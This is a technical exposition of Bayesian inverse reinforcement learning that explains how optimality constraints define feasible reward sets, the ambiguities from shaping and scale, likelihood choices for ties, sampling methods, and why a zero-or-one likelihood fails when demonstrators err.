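# Bayesian reward inference from constraints that explain observed behaviour

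## From observed behaviour to constraints on the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, that measures how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, describe the inverse task as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, which spares a designer from specifying a reward by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by letting it watch someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

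One Bayesian approach treats each observed choice as a test of possible reward functions. Any reward function under which the choice would have been a mistake gets probability zero, and the observer divides the probability among those that pass. This approach has three problems. A great many reward functions pass, including some absurd ones. Real agents make mistakes, and a single mistake can eliminate the true reward function. The agent may also have been unable to take the action that looks better to the observer. All three problems start with the tests, which come from the standard theory of sequential decisions.

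### Values and advantages

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose a cat can move between two rooms, the kitchen (state 1) and the study (state 2). In either room it can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. Whichever action it takes, it receives reward R1 for each step it begins in the kitchen and R2 for each step it begins in the study. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One example is "switch in the kitchen, stay in the study".

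Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. If R1 = 0, R2 = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policy above has V(2) = 10 and V(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The function Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy only afterwards:

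Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state under P(s′|s,a). A cat that stays in the kitchen for one step too many gets Q(1,stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the gain from this single departure. Here it is 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, so dawdling in the kitchen lowers the cat's return by 0.9. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

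Three more terms come from Bayesian statistics. The prior is the observer's probability for each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour: say one half that the cat prefers the kitchen and one half that it prefers the study. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate. Perhaps a study-lover would walk to the study nine times in ten and a kitchen-lover three times in ten. The posterior is the observer's probability after seeing the behaviour, and it is proportional to prior times likelihood, which in this case makes 0.75 for the study and 0.25 for the kitchen. (Giving probability zero to whatever fails a test amounts to a likelihood with only two values, one and zero.)

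### The inverse problem

In the standard setting, described in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), the observer has an MDP without its reward and a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that the demonstrator produced by following its policy. The demonstrator is the agent being observed, which much of the literature calls the expert. The observer also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy relates to its reward. The policy may be assumed to be exactly optimal, optimal to within some threshold, or random in a way that favours better actions. *Reward Compatibility* points out that these assumptions lead to different conclusions about the reward from the same policy. This section assumes exact optimality, the oldest and simplest of these.

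To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer must know the environment, because what a choice reveals about the reward depends on what the alternatives would have led to. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) illustrates this with an agent facing four paths, each leading to a different object, and a human who recommends one of them. The human may like the treasure better than the carrot and still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. An observer who did not know about the difficulty would wrongly conclude that the human prefers the carrot.

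An observer also rarely has the demonstrator's full policy. Of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell's paper, two take the full policy as given and the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which they call the more realistic case. The full policy is still the place to start, because it is the most that behaviour in one environment can reveal.

### Ng and Russell's conditions

A policy is optimal if and only if no action in any state has positive advantage. Each direction requires a proof.

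Suppose first that some action a has positive advantage in some state s. The demonstrator could then get a higher expected return by taking a once in s and following its usual policy afterwards, so the usual policy was not optimal. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) give this reason in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* for including the condition in their definition of a feasible reward.

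The converse takes a little more work, since a policy that no single departure can improve might conceivably still lose to a rival that departs from it everywhere. It cannot. If no advantage is positive, then for every state and action

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

If another policy chooses the actions, we can apply the inequality to its first action, then to V(s′) on the right with its second action, and so on. After n rounds, V(s) is at least that policy's discounted reward over n steps plus γⁿ times an average of V. The last term goes to zero as n grows, so V(s) is at least the other policy's value at s.

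These inequalities, one for each state-action pair, are the consistency constraints that a reward must satisfy for the observed behaviour to be optimal under it. The rewards that satisfy all of them make up the feasible reward set. For an action the demonstrator takes, the inequality must hold with equality, because V(s) is an average of Q(s,a) over the actions taken, and if none of them is above the average, none can be below it. Lindner and colleagues state the conditions as zero advantage for actions taken and non-positive advantage for the rest. They add that if the advantage is strictly negative for every action not taken, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

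When the reward depends on the state alone, r(s,a) = R(s) is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. All that is left is where the actions lead:

E[V(s′)] after the demonstrator's action ≥ E[V(s′)] after any other action.

Ng and Russell derived this form. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, Oh derives it in a few lines from the requirement that the chosen action maximise Q. It still depends on the reward through V.

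The conditions above apply in every state, including states that the demonstrator never enters. Lazzati and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the policy earn the maximum return from where the demonstrator starts, so its actions in states it never reaches don't matter. This definition suits an observer who works from trajectories, since a trajectory contains no information about actions in unvisited states. For the cat, who starts in the kitchen and ends up in the study, the two definitions agree.

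### Linear inequalities and a cone

The constraints would be awkward to use if the reward entered them in a complicated way, and at first sight it does, since V depends on every reward the demonstrator will ever meet. But for a fixed policy that dependence is only a weighted sum. Let P now stand for the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's own actions and r for the list of rewards that those actions earn. The value function satisfies V = r + γPV, which is the Bellman equation: value now equals reward now plus discounted value next. Solving it gives

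V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The observer knows γ, the transition probabilities and the policy, so the inverse matrix consists of plain numbers. V is linear in the reward, Q is linear in the reward, and each consistency constraint is a linear inequality.

There are also few constraints. In an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state leaves three alternatives per state, which gives 30 inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, instead expresses optimality as a comparison between the demonstrator's policy and every other policy. The same MDP has 4¹⁰ policies that pick one action per state, a little over a million, but the argument about single departures reduces the comparisons needed to 30.

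Linear inequalities with zero on one side define a convex cone. If a reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum. Any weighted average of feasible rewards is therefore feasible, so an observer can average over the set and get a reward that satisfies the same inequalities.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cone geometrically. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and a policy's total reward is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward vector. A reward makes the demonstrator optimal when no point in the polytope lies further in the direction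 of the reward vector than the demonstrator's own point. The directions that meet this condition form the normal cone at that point. Many directions do so if the point is at a corner of the polytope, but hardly any do if it is on a flat face away from the edges.

The feasible set of rewards may not be convex if the observer knows only part of the policy. Suppose a visitor to a building turns left at the entrance, towards two rooms worth x and y, instead of right, towards a room worth z. All three rooms are the same distance away, and the observer sees only the turn. If the visitor is optimal, then the better of x and y is at least z. The rewards (x, y, z) = (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 2, 1.5) both satisfy this constraint, but their midpoint (1, 1, 1.5) does not, because turning right would then have been better. Each way of completing the policy, by going on to x or going on to y, has its own convex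 cone of rewards, and the feasible set is the union of the two. An observer with incomplete data must therefore either fill in the missing part of the policy or work with a set that may not be convex.

### The explicit form

The inequalities let an observer check a given reward. Solving them for the reward gives a formula that generates every reward that passes the check and makes the remaining freedom easy to see.

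Write L(s,a) for the loss that the demonstrator would suffer by taking action a once in state s, which is the advantage with its sign reversed. The consistency constraints require L to be zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. Since Q(s,a) falls short of V(s) by exactly this loss, there are two expressions for Q(s,a): V(s) − L(s,a), and r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Setting them equal and solving for the reward gives

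r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − L(s,a).

The first term is the total reward that the demonstrator can expect from this state onwards, and the second is the part expected after action a. Their difference is the immediate reward that the action would need to give to keep the total at V(s). The reward equals this difference for actions that the demonstrator takes, and this difference minus a penalty, which may be zero, for the others.

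The second term should have a minus sign, although the formula has also appeared with a plus. Lindner and colleagues prove a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting (they credit the discounted one to Metelli and colleagues, 2021). Their Lemma 4 gives the next-state term a plus sign, but the first line of their proof has the minus. The cat example confirms the minus. Suppose V(1) = 10, V(2) = 0, γ = 0.9 and all losses are zero. With the minus sign, the cat gets a reward of 10 for moving to the study and 1 for staying in the kitchen. Staying for one step and then moving gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as moving at once. With a plus sign, staying would give a reward of 19 and delaying the move by one step would give 19 + 9 = 28, so the policy that the formula was meant to make optimal would be far from optimal. The wrong sign does not affect the error bound that Lindner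 and colleagues later derive, because the bound uses the absolute value of that term.

Conversely, any values of V, combined with any non-negative values of L on the actions not taken, give a feasible reward. For the demonstrator's own actions, the formula reduces to the Bellman equation, r = V − γ E[V(s′)]. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution for V, so the chosen V is the policy's value function under the new reward, and the chosen values of L are its losses.

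A reward function for 10 states and 4 actions has 40 entries. The formula also has 40 free numbers, made up of 10 values that can be anything and 30 losses that can be anything from zero upwards. So complete knowledge of a policy that takes one action per state does not reduce the dimension of the space of rewards. It only restricts the rewards to a solid region with 30 flat boundaries. The dimension falls only if the demonstrator mixes several actions in the same state, because the losses of those actions must then all be zero.

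Kim and colleagues derive an equivalent description using linear programming. In their account, a reward is feasible if there is some v with v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action, and if the demonstrator's total reward equals the value of v at the start. The slack in each inequality is the loss L, and the equality forces it to zero for every state and action the demonstrator visits. Standard optimisation software can use the feasible set directly in this form.

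### The two-state example

Back to the cat, now with R1 and R2 unknown. It walks from the kitchen to the study and stays there, and its policy is to switch in state 1 and stay in state 2. Its values are

V(2) = R2 / (1 − γ) and V(1) = R1 + γ R2 / (1 − γ).

The reward depends only on the state, so the constraints compare next states. In the kitchen, switching leads to the study and staying leads to the kitchen, so V(2) ≥ V(1). In the study, staying has to beat switching, and again V(2) ≥ V(1). Subtracting the two expressions above leaves

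V(2) − V(1) = R2 − R1,

with every γ gone. Both constraints therefore reduce to R2 ≥ R1, for a patient cat and an impatient one alike. (At γ = 0 exactly, the cat cares about nothing beyond the present step, both actions are equally good and the behaviour reveals nothing.)

The explicit form gives the same constraint. Staying and switching in the kitchen have the same reward only if the loss from staying equals γ(V(2) − V(1)), and the corresponding loss in the study is the same. A loss cannot be negative, so R2 ≥ R1. With R1 = 0, R2 = 1 and γ = 0.9, both losses are 0.9, as before.

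In the plane with axes R1 and R2, the feasible set is the half-plane on one side of the diagonal. It contains the obvious candidate (0, 1), but also (−10, −9), under which the cat dislikes both rooms and chose the one it dislikes less, and (3, 3), under which the cat is indifferent between them.

### What the constraints cannot distinguish

The simplest case is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has value zero and every advantage is zero, so every inequality holds whatever the demonstrator did. Any other constant reward also satisfies every inequality. Fixing the scale does not rule out constant rewards. Kim and colleagues require the entries of a reward to be non-negative and add up to one, but the reward with equal entries still satisfies all the constraints. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their algorithms.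 They picked the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from others, which is one of several ways to choose among the rewards that satisfy the constraints.

The next ambiguity is the reward's scale. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every advantage by the same number without changing its sign, so we can't infer from exactly optimal behaviour how strongly the demonstrator cares.

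The third ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found that, besides rescaling the reward by a positive factor or adding a constant, one can assign any number Φ(s), a "potential", to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing the optimal policy. After discounting, the γΦ(s′) added on entering s′ cancels the −Φ(s′) added on leaving it, so over an infinite path only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies and the advantages unchanged.

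The table applies this to the cat, with R1 = 0, R2 = 1 and γ = 0.9. The kitchen's potential is zero throughout.

| Potential of the study | Stay in kitchen | Kitchen to study | Stay in study | Study to kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| −100 | 0 | −90 | 11 | 101 |

All three rows make the same policy optimal, and in all three a departure from it incurs a loss of exactly 0.9, but the cat's preferences differ. In the first, the cat likes being in the study. In the second, it gets nothing from being there but enjoys arriving and hates leaving. In the third, it takes a large penalty to enter and then passes up a large reward for leaving. Shaping is also the same freedom as the choice of V in the explicit form, since adding Φ-shaping to a feasible reward replaces V by V − Φ and leaves the losses unchanged. When Φ equals V, the reward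 consists only of penalties for the actions not taken.

Assuming that the cat's reward depends only on the room rules out the second and third rows. In the two-state example, this assumption reduces the ambiguity to a constant reward, a scale factor and an added constant, but it does not do so in general. If we add a balcony as state 3, let the cat walk from any room to any other, and observe that it goes to the balcony and stays, the constraints become R3 ≥ R1 and R3 ≥ R2, which do not rank the kitchen against the study. The rewards (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) are both feasible, and no rescaling or shaping turns one into the other.

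This is consistent with the 1999 result, which also shows that, conversely, any transformation outside the family can change the optimal policy in some MDP, unless one assumes more about the MDP. An observer who knows the environment has made such an assumption, so a larger set of rewards is indistinguishable to that observer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

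The importance of these ambiguities depends on how the reward will be used. If the observer only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, shaping and rescaling are harmless, though a constant reward is useless even there. In a different environment, the choice between feasible rewards can matter. If the balcony door is shut, the best policies under the two feasible rewards of the last example take the cat to different rooms. Changing the discount factor can matter as much. If γ is lowered from 0.9 to 0.89 in the third row of the table, entering the study and staying there is worth −90 + 0.89 × 100 = −1. This is less than the zero that the cat gets by never leaving the kitchen, so the best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay. Under the original reward, the best policy is still to go to the study.

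*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a more general result. If an observer's model of the demonstrator predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by shaping, the observer cannot guarantee that the learnt reward will work under a different discount factor, except in environments where discounting never affects the best policy. The paper proves a similar result about changes in the transition probabilities for a wide class of models.

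More demonstrations from the same environment do not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified, a point Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit to Russell (1998). Demonstrations from other environments can help, since each environment has its own cone and the true reward lies in all of them. For example, watching the cat with the balcony shut would show which of the other two rooms it prefers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how an observer limited to a certain number of environments can choose them to learn a reward that transfers to a whole family of environments.

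### Two meanings of "constraint"

So far, "constraint" has meant a condition that the observer imposes on the reward, and the demonstrator need not know that it exists. The literature on decision processes also uses the word for a limit on what the agent may do. Çelikok and colleagues list constrained MDPs among the variants of the standard problem. In these, a second function assigns a cost to each state and action, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a ceiling. A ban on entering some state is an extreme case.

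Consistency constraints on the reward are easy to confuse with restrictions on what the agent can do, because both can account for the same behaviour. Suppose that a cat stays in the kitchen all day, and let R1 and R2 be its rewards for being in the kitchen and the study. If it was free to enter the study, the consistency constraint is R1 ≥ R2, and the observer has learnt something about its tastes. If the study door was shut, the behaviour fits any values of R1 and R2. The shut door is a restriction, and it is a hidden restriction if the observer does not know about it.

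## Giving probability zero to every reward that fails a constraint

Suppose the observer knows every action the demonstrator could have taken, and the demonstrator never makes a mistake. A reward that fails a consistency constraint then cannot be the demonstrator's reward, so its probability should be zero. Bayes' rule determines the probabilities of the other rewards.

With this zero-or-one likelihood, and F for the feasible set, the posterior is

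P(r | behaviour) = P(r) / P(F) if r is in F, and 0 otherwise,

where P(F) is the total prior probability of the feasible set. The observer cuts the prior down to F and scales up what remains until it adds up to one. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use the same operation. They restrict a measure on the space of rewards to those that explain a policy, and divide by the measure of that region (which in their case also includes rewards under which the policy is slightly suboptimal).

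Dividing by P(F) raises the probability of every reward that satisfies the constraints by the same factor. If the prior makes one of these rewards twice as probable as another, it is still twice as probable afterwards. The behaviour only rules rewards out, so any difference in probability among the remaining rewards comes from the prior.

### A choice of flats

Someone is looking for a flat and cares about size and quiet. Four flats have these scores:

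| Flat | Size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The person's reward for a flat is a weighted sum of its size and quiet scores, with weights (cos t, sin t) for an angle t between 0 and 90 degrees. At 0 degrees only size matters, at 90 only quiet matters, and at 45 they matter equally. The weight vector always has length one, which fixes the scale of the reward. The observer starts with a uniform prior over t. The person makes only one decision and nothing follows it, so the constraints are direct comparisons of the flats' rewards.

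The person first chooses C when A, B and C are on offer. C is at least as good as A if

0.6 cos t + 0.6 sin t ≥ cos t,

which simplifies to tan t ≥ 2/3, or t ≥ 33.7 degrees. The comparison with B gives tan t ≤ 3/2, or t ≤ 56.3 degrees. The posterior is uniform between these two angles, an interval that held 25% of the prior.

Later, B and C are no longer available, and the person chooses A over D. This requires cos t ≥ 0.2 cos t + 0.9 sin t, so tan t ≤ 8/9 and t ≤ 41.6 degrees. Only the angles from 33.7 to 41.6 degrees are consistent with both choices, and they had 8.8% of the prior probability.

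Although each angle either satisfies the constraints or is ruled out, the posterior gives graded predictions. For example, this person would take C over D if t is below 53.1 degrees, which has a probability of 59% under the prior, 86% after the first choice and 100% after the second.

The demonstrator does not have to be optimal, as long as the reward determines the choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a person makes two items while a robot watches. Her reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, and the robot has a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. Suppose her rule is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The paper proves that a robot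 that will learn nothing more should act as if the mean were the true value. If the robot can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, it should therefore make 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

### Combining observations

If the observer had first seen the flat-hunter choose A over D, that choice would have left the angles from 0 to 41.6 degrees, or 46% of the prior. The choice of C would then have narrowed them to the same final interval. The order doesn't matter because the likelihoods of separate observations multiply, and a product of zeros and ones is one only if every factor is one. A reward must therefore satisfy every constraint, so the feasible set for several observations is the intersection of their separate feasible sets. Seeing the same choice a hundred times therefore has the same effect as seeing it once.

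Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work out the constraints for many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, comparisons between two robot paths, physical corrections to a robot's movement and switching a robot off. In each case, the option that the person chose must have at least as much reward as the alternatives. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug, and the unknown weights concern staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the observer can rule out all weights under which walking on the rug is good, but learns nothing about the goal. A full demonstration also rules out weights under which reaching the goal is bad, because some of the alternative paths never get there. With demonstrations, however,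 the observer has to guess the alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

The fraction of the prior that remains after an observation is a natural measure of how much the observation reveals. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses this measure to choose what a robot should show people. In its example, a delivery robot has three reward weights, for crossing mud, recharging its battery and taking a step. The person watching starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length one, which form the surface of a sphere. The robot takes a detour of two steps around some mud. If it is optimal, steps cannot have positive reward, since it would otherwise have wandered about, and the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least that of two steps. These constraints leave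 a wedge 26.6 degrees wide out of 360, or 7.4% of the sphere. If the robot then drives through mud to avoid a detour of four steps, the mud penalty is at most that of four steps, which leaves 3.5% of the sphere, including the true ratio of three to one between the mud and step penalties.

An observation may also leave the feasible set unchanged. For exactly optimal demonstrators, a theorem by Kim and colleagues implies that a new demonstrator always shrinks the set if it visits a state-action pair that no earlier demonstrator visited. Before the new observation, the set includes the reward that assigns the same positive value to every pair the earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. The earlier demonstrators all achieve the maximum return under this reward, so it satisfies their constraints. The new demonstrator achieves less because it spends some of its time on other pairs,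 so its behaviour rules this reward out.

If the demonstrator is optimal, this approach has two considerable advantages. First, the observer does not have to choose an error rate. A model of an imperfect demonstrator needs at least one number for how imperfect the demonstrator is, which may not be possible to infer from the behaviour. Second, the observer does not need to know how large the demonstrator's rewards are, because rescaling a reward never changes whether it satisfies the constraints.

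### What to do about ties

The zero-or-one likelihood is not strictly a probability of behaviour. The demonstrator takes exactly one action at a time, so the probabilities of the available actions should add up to one. But if the reward is zero everywhere in an environment with four actions, all four are optimal, so each has a likelihood of one and they add up to four.

We can fix this by assuming that a demonstrator with several optimal actions chooses among them uniformly at random. If there are n optimal actions, each has probability 1/n, and every other action has probability zero. This tie-splitting likelihood is the error-free case of the model in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013), and the softmax choice model approaches it as the inverse temperature goes to infinity. The tie-splitting likelihood is zero for exactly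 the same rewards as the zero-or-one likelihood, but the two can weight the remaining rewards very differently.

If the observer sees ten choices, each of which is the only optimal action under a reward r, both likelihoods give r a weight of 1. The zero-or-one likelihood also gives the all-zero reward a weight of 1, so if the two rewards start out equally probable, they remain so however many such choices the observer sees. The tie-splitting likelihood gives the all-zero reward a weight of 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

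Unlike fixing the scale of the reward, tie-splitting partly solves the problem of degenerate rewards, because it penalises every constant reward as heavily as the all-zero one. But a reward that is almost constant can still get the full weight of 1. For example, if we subtract a millionth from a constant reward for every action that the demonstrator passed up, each observed action becomes uniquely optimal.

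Splitting probability equally among tied actions can also give the true reward a lower likelihood than a false one. Melo and Lopes remark that it is fairly common for a state to have several optimal actions, and their test problems include such states. Suppose someone walks diagonally across a large square towards the far corner and has two equally good moves at each of the first ten steps. If the true reward is for reaching the corner, the likelihood of those ten steps is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A contrived reward for following exactly this route has a likelihood of 1. The prior can make up for the difference, because there is one such contrived reward for each of the 1,024 possible routes, and they have to share whatever probability the observer gives to people who love particular routes. If the prior is careless and doesn't make up for the difference, the contrived reward comes out more probable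 than the true one.

The assumption that the demonstrator breaks each tie afresh may be wrong. Someone who was indifferent between four actions might pick one at random on the first day and keep to it out of habit. Ten identical choices in the same state would then have a probability of 1/4, not about one in a million. For problems with several optimal actions, Melo and Lopes switch to an update that depends only on whether the observed action is among the optimal ones. They call it more conservative because it eliminates candidate rewards more slowly. When the error rate is zero, this update is the zero-or-one likelihood, which therefore suits an observer who does not know how the demonstrator breaks ties.

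The choice of likelihood makes no difference in the flat-hunter example because ties occur only at isolated angles, such as the one where C and A are equal. A uniform prior gives each of these angles probability zero.

### Testing a finite list of rewards

With a finite list of candidate rewards, the calculation is short:

1. Give each candidate a prior probability.
2. Solve the MDP for each candidate. The result is Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.
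3. Delete every candidate for which some observed action has less than the highest Q* in its state.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum. (For the tie-splitting likelihood, first divide each one by the number of optimal actions at every observation.)

Q* is defined assuming optimal behaviour after the observed action, so the procedure also works for incomplete trajectories, such as the earlier visitor's, where the observer sees only the first turn.

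Here is the result for the cat from the earlier examples after it walks from the kitchen to the study and stays there for one step.

| Candidate | Prior | Posterior, zero-or-one | Posterior, tie-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the kitchen | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers the study | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Indifferent | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Most of the computation is in step 2, but the observer does it only once per candidate. After that, the observer only has to compare stored numbers for each new observation. Because computers round numbers, step 3 needs a small numerical margin, or two actions with exactly equal values might not count as tied.

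Melo and Lopes draw their list of candidate rewards from the prior, then weight each one in proportion to its prior density. Taken literally, this counts the prior twice, because random draws already produce more candidates where the density is high. Equal weights would be correct, though the two weightings are the same under a flat prior.

If the observer can ask the demonstrator what it would do in a particular state, it can delete candidates very quickly. When there are two actions and half of the remaining candidates predict each one, each answer removes half of the list, so 20 answers can single out one candidate in a million. Melo and Lopes prove that the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, provided that each candidate has a single optimal action per state and the candidates' predictions change gradually enough from state to state. A list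 with a reward for every possible policy does not meet this condition. With such a list, the answer in one state gives no information about the others, so the observer has to ask about every state.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also work with a finite list of candidate rewards, but they start by sampling complete policies that fit the observed behaviour. For each policy and each candidate reward, they calculate the most that the policy loses in any state. They then restrict and renormalise the rewards separately for each policy and average the results. This can give a different answer from cutting down the prior once. Suppose two policies fit the data equally well, and the rewards that explain the first hold 6% of the prior while those that explain the second hold 2%, with no overlap. Cutting down the prior once gives the two groups odds of three to one, while renormalising within each policy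 and then averaging gives even odds.

Any finite list of rewards may omit the true one. If the observer considers only the angles 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees, the flat-hunter's choice of C rules out every angle except 45, and the choice of A over D rules out 45 as well. No candidates are left, even though a person with an angle of 38 degrees would have made both choices without any mistake.

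### Sampling from a continuous range of rewards

A continuous prior avoids gaps of this kind, but it cannot be flat over all possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the feasible set is unbounded, so a constant density over it would add up to infinity. The observer has to bound the rewards first, for instance by limiting every entry to between −1 and 1 or fixing the length of the weight vector.

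The simplest way to calculate with the posterior is rejection sampling. The observer draws a reward from the prior, solves the MDP with it, and keeps the reward only if it passes every test. The kept rewards are independent draws from the exact posterior, so their average and predictions approximate those of the whole feasible set.

If a share q of the prior satisfies the constraints, the observer needs 1/q draws on average for each reward kept. The flat-hunter's observer needs 4 draws after the first choice and about 11 after the second. This number grows quickly in larger problems. In the earlier MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, almost every reward makes exactly one of the million or so policies optimal, so the policies' shares of the prior add up to one and average about one in a million. An observer who knows the full policy can expect to solve about a million MDPs for a single sample.

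A random walk that stays inside the feasible set wastes far less effort. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the use of random walks in this field to Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which used one because rewards form a continuous space. For the strict likelihood, the walk begins at a feasible reward and proposes a small random step. If the new reward satisfies every constraint, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it stays where it is and the observer counts the current reward again. Under a uniform prior, the walk in the long run spends equal time in equal volumes of the set. Under any other prior, it accepts a feasible step to a less probable reward with probability equal to the new reward's prior density divided by the current reward's.

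Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, run such a walk on the surface where the absolute values of the reward weights add up to one, but with a softmax likelihood. They solve an MDP for every proposal, starting from the previous policy. This usually takes only a few rounds of policy improvement, because a small step rarely changes the optimal policy much. With a strict likelihood and a fully known policy, the observer doesn't need to solve an MDP for each proposal, because the constraints are linear inequalities (30 in the 10-state example) that can be checked with a few sums.

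Successive rewards in the walk resemble each other, so a thousand steps contain less information than a thousand independent draws. The walk must also start from a reward that satisfies every constraint. A constant reward always does, but it lies on the boundary of every constraint, and nearly every step from it violates at least one. Linear programming can find a better starting point when the observer knows the whole policy.

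When the observed behaviour is incomplete, the feasible set may consist of separate pieces. Suppose a visitor passes up a lukewarm room with a snack worth 0.5 and heads towards a hot room worth w and a cold room worth −w, but disappears from view before choosing between them. Then w is either at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. A random walk that starts in one of these ranges and takes small steps will never reach the other, so the observer should start several walks in different places.

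### A zero is permanent

All of this depends on the demonstrator being perfect. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so once the observer gives a reward probability zero, no later evidence can raise it.

If the flat-hunter's true angle is 50 degrees, choosing C was correct, but choosing A over D was a mistake, perhaps because the person misread the listing. D is worth 0.82 to this person and A only 0.64. The observer assumes the choice was correct and concludes that the angle lies between 33.7 and 41.6 degrees, which gives the true angle probability zero. The feasible set isn't empty, so the observer has no sign of the mistake, and because the set is narrower than before, the observer becomes more confident. Later choices cannot restore 50 degrees, though they may contradict the mistaken choice and leave no feasible reward, in which case the posterior is undefined.

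A single choice that is not optimal under the true reward rules that reward out. If the demonstrator errs independently in 1% of its choices, the probability that the true reward is still possible is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after 100 observations and 0.7% after 500. More data therefore makes it almost certain that the true reward is ruled out, although more data usually protects an inference against occasional errors.

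The theorems about shrinking the feasible set do not solve the problem of wrongly excluded rewards, because they assume it does not arise. Kim and colleagues assume that the data never exclude any of the rewards they want to recover. Melo and Lopes prove that their method converges on the right hypothesis only if the observer does not underestimate the demonstrator's error rate. An observer who sets that rate to zero meets this condition only when the demonstrator makes no errors.

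A demonstrator may even have good reason to break the assumption. In the example of paperclips and staples, a person who maximises only her immediate reward makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that applies this rule strictly and sees two staples infers that θ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and makes 90 staples. Now let θ be 0.49. The person gets 1.02 from making two staples and 1 from making one of each, so the strict rule predicts two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she made one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this is her best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. When the robot sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 1/2 and gives the true value probability zero. It still does what she wants in this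 case, but the error could matter in later tasks.

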